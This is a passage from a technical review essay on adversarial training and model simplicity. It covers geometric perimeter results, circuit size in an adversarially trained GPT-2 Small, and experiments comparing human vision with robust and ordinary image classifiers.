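This result is hard to interpret because the more complex models resisted direct attacks better but transferred attacks worse. If they really had larger margins, we would expect them to resist both better. An attack that follows a model's gradients can fail because the gradients are misleading, even if a perturbation that would fool the model lies close by. Alternatively, transferred perturbations may mostly contain fine patterns that many networks share, which a model with a stronger simplicity bias would tend to ignore.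 Stronger attacks that don't rely on gradients would help separate these explanations.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

Adversarial training seems to push in the opposite direction. For a classifier with two classes, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, showed that

robust error = standard error + ε · perimeter

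The perimeter term, multiplied by ε, is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The equation is exact and not very surprising, since an attacker can only succeed on examples that are already wrong or close enough to push across the boundary. It also links robust error to the length of the boundary. Suppose the data fill a square with sides of length 1 evenly, and ε is 0.01. A straight boundary across the square has about 2% of the data within reach, while one that wiggles gently enough to be five times as long has about 10%. Minimizing robust error therefore means minimizing ordinary error plus a penalty on long boundaries. In this work, a "simple" function is one with a short boundary, or a small one in higher dimensions, which is close to saying that the function varies slowly.

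Ordinary training has no such penalty. If the data don't determine the boundary, for example because both labels are equally likely in some region, then many classifiers have the lowest possible error, some with very long boundaries. Adversarial training picks the one of these with the smallest perimeter as the budget shrinks towards zero, according to *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022).

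That result let the classifier be any region at all. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended it in October to networks with one hidden layer and a finite training set. As the numbers of examples and neurons grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, the best networks approach a classifier f that has the lowest possible error and, among those, minimizes

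average of ‖∇f(x)‖ + α · (size of the weights needed to represent f)

Here α sets the balance between the two terms. For ℓ∞ attacks, the norm in the first term is the sum of the absolute slopes with respect to each pixel. Penalties of this form tend to set many of the slopes to zero, so the function depends on fewer pixels at any given point. In a two-dimensional example with a strip where the right answer was undetermined, ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated to fit individual training points, while adversarial training produced a short boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes.

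This is the clearest case of an ordinary network being more complex than it needs to be. However, the theorem is about the best possible networks rather than the ones gradient descent finds. It also covers a method closely related to adversarial training, and the two are equivalent only for certain loss functions.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, limit how much simplification to expect from a small perturbation budget ε. They assume that there is only one most accurate classifier and that one label becomes clearly more likely farther from its boundary. The most robust classifier's boundary then stays close to the most accurate one, within a distance proportional to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth and to √ε if it has corners. Adversarial training can smooth out small wiggles, but with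 a small budget it can't replace an intricate boundary with a simple one if accuracy requires the intricate one.

Morris and colleagues present their result as the complement of Nakkiran's. Requiring robustness lowers accuracy a lot when the available classifiers are too simple, but only a little when they are flexible enough. The guarantee is far from practical for photographs, because its finite-data version needs more than ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is 10^4608 for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072 pixel values.

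### Short boundaries that are not simple

Robust classifiers have small perimeters, but Nakkiran's robust classifier is more complex than the fragile one. Both are true because the perimeter in the equation measures how much data lies near the boundary, regardless of the boundary's shape.

We can check this on the task with 40,000 coordinates. The plain sum has a single flat boundary, but a typical example is only 800/40,000 = 0.02 from it in ℓ∞ distance. Nearly all the data lie within the attacker's reach, so the perimeter term is close to its maximum. The rule that rounds first has a boundary made of a huge number of flat pieces, but they run through the empty space between data points. No example is within 0.5 of the boundary, so its length adds nothing to the perimeter term, which is zero.

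A small perimeter implies a simple shape only if the data leave no such gaps. Lunk and colleagues rule gaps out by assuming some chance of data everywhere in the region. Photographs fill almost none of the space of possible pixel values, so a robust classifier of photographs could have a very complicated boundary even though adversarial training penalizes perimeter.

Gaussian data have no gaps either, and there a small boundary does make a function easier to learn. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) studies classifiers for which the probability that a point lies within distance r of the boundary is at most K · r, for every r. As r shrinks to zero, that probability divided by 2r approaches the boundary's Gaussian surface area. Earlier work had shown that the time needed to learn a function depends on this surface area. If we accept an extra error of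 a, the learning time is about d^(K²/a²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

Even when the best classifier was robust, the earlier method could return a fragile one of similar accuracy. Lange and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a robust one. It takes about the same time as the earlier method when K · r is no more than about a, and in general its running time has K²/a⁴ in the exponent. So for Gaussian data, learning a robust classifier takes little more computation than learning an accurate one, as long as a robust one exists.

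K also differs from the number of flat pieces that Shah and colleagues count. If a region is the overlap of m half-spaces, its boundary can have m flat pieces, but K grows only as √(log m). A boundary with many pieces may therefore still be simple in the sense that matters for learning time, although K can grow as fast as m if the classifier combines the half-spaces arbitrarily.

But "robust" has a weak meaning here. A flat boundary through the centre of the data counts as highly robust, with a K of about 0.8. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical Gaussian point is about 55 from the centre, but half of all points are within 0.67 of that boundary. A classical theorem shows that no other boundary dividing Gaussian data in half keeps the points farther away, so every such classifier has adversarial examples at about 1% of a typical input's length. These results show that functions with small boundaries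 are easy to learn, but they can't explain why people classify photographs so much more robustly than that.

### Robust networks that still ignore complex patterns

Adversarial training could also change which patterns a network uses. In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, ordinary networks rely entirely on the simplest pattern. Using more patterns would give a larger margin, so adversarial training ought to lead networks to use more of them. Shah and colleagues tested this with 20 coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Ten had five slabs and ten had seven. The seven-slab coordinates need more boundary pieces but have wider gaps between the classes. A classifier that uses only the five-slab coordinates can withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 0.30, and one that uses all 20 can withstand about 0.62.

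Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer reached 100% robust accuracy at budgets of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab coordinates. Scrambling the five-slab coordinates reduced their accuracy to chance, but scrambling the seven-slab ones had no effect. At a budget of 0.30, robustness required the more complex seven-slab coordinates, and training failed, leaving the networks at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Networks with 200 neurons per layer already failed at a budget of 0.2.

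The robust networks were therefore more complex than ordinary ones in that they used more directions, but the kind of pattern they used was no more complex. The failure at 0.30 also fits Nakkiran's argument, because training did not find a robust classifier even though one existed and the wider networks were large enough to represent it.

The pictures with a digit above a vehicle gave a similar result. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicle. This result is weaker evidence, because the digit alone was enough for almost perfect robustness and using the vehicle could have added little.

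### Smaller circuits in a robust language model

None of these measures shows how much of a network someone would have to trace to explain what it does. Elimadi, the independent researcher whose toy networks dropped features under adversarial training, measured this in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The results are in a September 2026 preprint, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

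Elimadi continued training copies of the model on the same billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and six had adversarial training at different strengths, with an attack that changed the lists of numbers representing the tokens. The attack raised the prediction loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy, compared with 1.64 in the ordinary one. Both copies remained almost perfect at indirect object identification, the task of continuing a text such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". The ordinary copy was right 99.6% of the time and the robust one 99.4%.

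The robust model looked simpler inside. A sparse autoencoder rebuilt its activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words, 1,196 compared with 1,612. Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the task. The model's attention heads and other main parts are joined by 32,491 connections, or edges. The method was roughly this:

1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the task and rank the edges.
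2. Keep the top k edges as they are. On all the others, substitute the values that the model computes when the two names are swapped.
3. Measure what share of the model's normal preference for the right name survives. This share is the circuit's faithfulness.
4. Repeat with larger values of k, each about twice the last, until faithfulness reaches a chosen target.

| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary model | Edges, robust model |
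|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Which model is simpler depends on how complete an explanation we want. A few hundred edges account for most of the ordinary model's behaviour, but the rest depends on so many edges that reaching 95% takes about half the edges in the model. The robust model needs more edges to account for most of its behaviour, but few additional ones to account for nearly all of it. Elimadi considers anything below 85% too unfaithful to count as a circuit, which would make the comparison at 70% irrelevant. That cut-off is a judgement, and someone who wants only a rough account might reasonably choose a lower one.

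The adversarially trained models consistently needed fewer edges at high faithfulness. All six adversarially trained copies needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness. In a second pair trained on different text, the ordinary model needed 8,000 and the robust one 2,000. Circuit sizes at 85% faithfulness hardly varied, even though the number of active features did, so feature counts would have predicted circuit size poorly at that level.

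This evidence comes from one author, one small model, and one task on which the two versions perform equally well. On a second task, picking a year later than a given one, the robust model's score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, so its smaller circuit there might just reflect a weaker ability. The ranking of edges is also an estimate. If it works better on robust models, they will seem to have smaller circuits even if the smallest possible circuits are the same size. If the result holds up, though, GPT-2 Small can do the first task equally well with a much more compact mechanism than ordinary training gave it. The ordinary model would then be more complex than it needs to be, in the sense of having more internal parts.

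### Whether the findings conflict

Nakkiran's constructions and Bubeck and Sellke's law concern the minimum complexity of a robust function, while the geometric theorems and the GPT-2 experiment concern the complexity that ordinary training leaves in a network and adversarial training removes. A single network could easily have too many stray wiggles or weak connections and also have too few parameters to be robust.

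The experiments on trained networks are harder to reconcile. Chang and colleagues found that more complex models resisted direct attacks better, while Elimadi's robust models needed smaller circuits for a nearly complete explanation. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either add or remove features, depending on the network's capacity and the task. But the Chang and Elimadi results don't directly contradict each other, because the first study changed the simplicity bias and measured robustness, while the second changed robustness and measured internal parts. A better test would take ordinary and adversarially trained versions of one image model, match them for standard accuracy, and apply both measures to each. Matching matters because adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy, and a network that has learned less may look simpler for that reason alone.

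## How model sensitivities compare with human vision, before and after adversarial training

A network can have a short boundary or a small circuit and still respond to patterns that nobody recognizes. Whether people can understand what it has learned depends partly on whether they respond to the same patterns. The claim that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people rests largely on people not noticing adversarial perturbations. But people can be influenced by changes they don't notice, and psychologists can detect such weak influences.

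### Brief glimpses of perturbed photographs

People with plenty of time name nearly every photograph correctly, which would hide a weak effect of adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore showed 38 people each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to identify the picture as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

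An attacker can't compute gradients for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled ten image classifiers at once and tested whether they also fooled people. They gave the classifiers an extra first layer that imitated the eye by blurring the picture more towards its edges. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10. People could see these perturbations, but without a time limit they generally still gave the original label.

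Any visible disturbance might cause mistakes, so the experiment had two controls:

- In one, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This keeps its strength and texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the real attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.
- In the other, they perturbed a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards "cat" or "dog" with a budget of 40, and asked people which of the two it was. Both answers are wrong, so poor image quality can't explain a preference for the one the attack targeted.

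People made more errors with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones, and in the second control they chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. That preference was statistically significant in their quicker answers but not in their slowest ones. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, apparently using the same data. They reported the increase in errors as 4 to 9 percentage points.

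They also point out that such large perturbations may cover the parts of the picture that people need. When 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still got 13.5% wrong with the real perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The flipped control doesn't rule out this explanation, because a flipped perturbation covers different parts of the picture. The airplane pictures are better evidence because they contained no cat or dog to cover.

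### Small perturbations with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing. They made weak influences measurable by asking questions that the photograph itself could not answer. The most convincing version went like this:

1. Take a photograph of something unrelated to the question, such as an omelette, and make two copies.
2. Perturb one copy so that classifiers lean towards "cat", and the other so that they lean towards "truck".
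3. Show both copies side by side for as long as the participant likes, and ask which looks more like a cat.
4. In other blocks of trials, ask which looks more like a truck.

A participant who always prefers the sharper or less distorted copy will agree with the classifiers on one question and disagree on the other, so such preferences cancel out. The 389 participants chose the predicted copy 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Two related experiments also found small shifts in the predicted direction, but each had a weakness that this one avoids, such as the possibility that one copy merely looked sharper. However, its question about omelettes is odd, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

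The effect was reliable even at a budget of 2, but people chose the predicted copy only 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If each answer is either determined by the perturbation or random, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human answers and 71% of the network's. Some of the random human answers were probably due to inattention, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

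Edges may partly explain what people were responding to. Some perturbations came from convolutional networks, which apply small local filters across the picture, and others from transformers, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When people chose between the two kinds at a perturbation budget of 16, they more often picked the transformer's image as the better example of the targeted class. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges and tended to follow edges in the original picture. Across image pairs, the difference in edge strength correlated weakly (0.16) with people's choices.

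This fits Springer and colleagues' suggestion that some fragile patterns are small pieces of visible things. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. If so, people are somewhat sensitive to the patterns in adversarial perturbations but give them much less weight than networks do. Even when a pattern slightly influences people's forced choices, they may not be able to describe it or use it to explain the network's answer.

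### Guessing the network's answer

People might be able to predict a network's mistakes even if they don't share them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures and asked them to guess its answer. The pictures included abstract patterns that an attacker had built from scratch, such as an orange-yellow blob that a network labelled "bagel", and most were not slightly altered photographs. In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a random one. They agreed with the network 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

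The second number gives a misleading impression of how much people agreed with the network, according to Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. In a later experiment, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so random guessing would give one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one, and reported agreement for about 90% of participants. By that standard, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with it too. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people matched the network:

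| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with a random alternative label | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the network's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with all labels shown | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns resembling television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
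| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row but modest for the altered digits, even though some attacks changed as many as 14% of their pixels.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from superficial features like colour. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano", which is an obvious guess when the other options are random labels. The researchers replaced the random labels with others that also suit an orange curve, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten patterns, people agreed with the network's label 49.8% of the time on average with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 classes and was more than 99% confident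 in its labels.

People matched newly generated noise-like images to the network's labels no better than chance. In another experiment, people saw images that at least nine of ten networks had given the same label. When offered competing alternatives, they chose that label slightly less often than chance. So people won't necessarily recognize a pattern that fools many networks.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could decipher the classic perturbation that makes a network label a panda a "gibbon". They argued that this might reflect the limits of human eyesight, and so reveal little about how people categorize what they see. Eyesight probably explains some cases, since some perturbations are too small for a monitor to display. But Dujmović and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain all of them, because networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes.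 People see these changes clearly but ignore them.

Zhou and Firestone also suggested that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, but no one thinks it is one. A classifier that has to pick a label can't express this distinction, so some of its strange answers may be partly due to that forced choice. Buckner also discusses this interpretation. It works best for patterns like the orange blob, and less well for an ordinary photograph of a panda, which looks far more like a panda than a gibbon.

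In the television-static experiment, participants became more accurate over the eight trials. This is weak evidence that people can learn unfamiliar patterns with practice, because by the last trial they may also have been choosing by elimination among images they had seen several times.

### What robust networks respond to

Adversarial training makes a network's responses look more meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues reported that the gradients of robust networks highlight visible parts of a picture, such as edges, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. In 2019, Logan Engstrom and several of the same researchers also reconstructed recognizable versions of photographs from a robust network's internal values, using essentially the same procedure as Ilyas and colleagues' filter.

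Fooling a robust network can require much the same changes to a picture that someone would make to fool a person. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, Davis describes attacks on the robust digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained. The classifier held up fairly well until attackers were allowed an ℓ2 perturbation of about 4. At that size, the attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4, or the middle-left part of an 8 to make it a 3.

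The essay gives a more striking example from Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who studied photographs. They trained networks against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of size up to 30. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgements about what the photographs showed. Random changes of size 30 did not have this effect.

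A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so two pictures can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart in ℓ2 distance. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of length 30 is less than a quarter of that, but spread evenly, it would alter every value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is more than the largest budget in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with unlimited viewing.

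Gaziv and colleagues showed that an attacker can use a robust network to find fairly small changes to a picture that make people see something very different, such as another kind of animal. They did not show that people have the same weaknesses as ordinary classifiers. The network must share some of people's sensitivities for the attack to work, but it could have others that people lack, because the attack needs only one effective direction of change for each picture.

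### Different images with the same internal response

An adversarial example exposes a network's response to a change that people ignore. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a change that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for failures of this second kind. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural photograph does. They made metamers as follows:

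1. Feed in a natural photograph and record the activations at one stage of the network.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Keep the network fixed and adjust the new image's pixels until its activations at that stage match the recorded ones.
4. Accept the image only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of photographs and the network gives both images the same label.
5. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

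If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognize the metamer. In all ten ordinary image classifiers in the first two experiments, people could recognize metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and came close to chance at the last ones. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks that classified spoken words gave similar results.

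Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on pictures with altered textures, a method known to make networks rely less on texture and more on shape, and found that the networks' metamers were as unrecognizable to people as before.

People recognized the metamers of all the adversarially trained image classifiers more often than those of ordinary ones. This was not an obvious result, since teaching a network to ignore changes that people ignore need not make it respond to the ones they notice. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not improve recognition. Making an ordinary network's metamers smoother did, but less than adversarial training. People still could not fully recognize the late-stage metamers of any robust network.

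More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers, either. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognized the metamers of one much more often. That version blurs its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. Robustness therefore does not reliably indicate how closely a network's responses match a person's.

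Other networks also failed to recognize many of the metamers that people could not. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to some changes in ways that are particular to that network and that the task does not require. By contrast, ordinary adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks, so they depend at least partly on sensitivities that networks share.

A network can have unrecognizable metamers even if it computes a simple function. A function that depends on only a few input directions ignores changes along all the others, as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the vehicle in the stacked pictures. This simplicity makes it easier to construct images that people can tell apart but the network treats alike. The late stages of photograph classifiers are a less extreme case, because a metamer must match many activations, but the same principle applies.

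### What adversarial training has not fixed

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a good deal since 2017, but attacks still cause the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison to misclassify about 18% of the test images, all of which it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. It also makes more mistakes on unaltered images than the best ordinary model.

Adversarial training also covers only the changes the training attack can make. Training against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for example, doesn't cover changing three colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 1, although that change is no larger in ℓ2 norm than some the budget allows. Even within the budget, a different method may find perturbations that the training attack misses. Davis notes that the robust digit classifiers of Mądry and colleagues remained vulnerable to some attacks that don't use gradients.

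A larger perturbation budget in adversarial training is not always better. If the budget is large enough, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, and a classifier that keeps the original label is wrong. When one commenter on Davis's essay asked how to choose the budget, another took a quick look at the digit results and suggested training just below the point where the altered digits would begin to fool people, since errors seemed to stay low until about there.

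If some attacks within the budget change what a picture shows, even a perfect classifier would have a robust accuracy below 100%, because the test still counts the original label as correct. Finding out how often this happens requires testing people as well as networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes both a study of how robustness scales and a human evaluation.

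### Whether adversarial training treats the cause

Davis's essay takes its title from a 2018 exchange between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it produced, which a powerful search could find and exploit. He doubted that any practical amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both.

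Davis thinks later evidence, especially from Gaziv and colleagues, favours Christiano. On this reading, adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and better methods can fix them.

The essay illustrates the role of geometry with an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. Their data lie on two spheres in many dimensions, centred at zero, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones, but most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length. Along some axes, the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres.

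A little algebra shows how both can be true. If the ellipsoid has n axes of lengths a₁, …, aₙ, a point x lies inside it when

x₁²/a₁² + … + xₙ²/aₙ² < 1

A typical point on the inner sphere has about 1/n of its squared length along each axis, so the sum is close to the average of the 1/aᵢ² values. For a typical point on the outer sphere, the sum is about 1.69 times that average. Both kinds of point are on the correct side if the average is between 0.59 and 1, whatever the individual values are. But if one axis has 1/aᵢ² = 1.5, the point where that axis meets the inner sphere gives a sum of 1.5 and is on the wrong side. Random points almost never fall so close to an axis, but an attacker can move a point towards it.

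The correct rule is just to check whether the distance from zero is above or below some number between 1 and 1.3. The network instead learned n different axis lengths, most of them wrong. This is a clear case of training missing a simple rule that was both accurate and robust, although the data are artificial and the rule suits this network's design unusually well.

A commenter disagreed with Davis, arguing that adversarial training treats only a symptom. In this commenter's view, ordinary networks rely too much on fine detail and also handle conflicting evidence badly. When a picture's fine detail suggests one class and its overall shape suggests another, a classifier should have low confidence, but networks often give a confident answer. Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore certain details without fixing how it handles such conflicts.

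Another commenter replied that heavy reliance on fine detail seems to fade as networks grow. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape about 96% of the time, and one very large vision transformer did so 87% of the time. The first commenter asked whether size alone had caused this or researchers had also changed the design and training to match people. No one in the thread settled the question. Feather and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the networks they tested that had been trained to rely less on texture still had metamers that people could not recognize.

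Adversarial training probably does more than suppress the particular responses that its attacks exploit, because it also made metamers more recognizable, although the training does not use them. The smaller circuits that Elimadi found in a robust language model may be another such side effect. But adversarial training has not removed the cause of the responses that attacks exploit, since people still fail to recognize many metamers of robust networks, and greater robustness does not reliably make them easier to recognize.

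The same commenter saw a further problem with using adversarial training beyond pictures, because the method needs a rule for which changes preserve the correct label. For photographs, researchers assume that any sufficiently small change does. Another commenter doubted that this holds for many categories that matter, such as whether a business plan will be profitable, since a tiny change to a plan might decide whether the business succeeds. A classifier that ignored all small changes would then be wrong about some plans. Someone replied that a category can have an irregular boundary and still be learnable. That may be true, but anyone training a robust classifier for such a category would have to find out which small changes matter, and they couldn't do that just by measuring how far apart two plans are.
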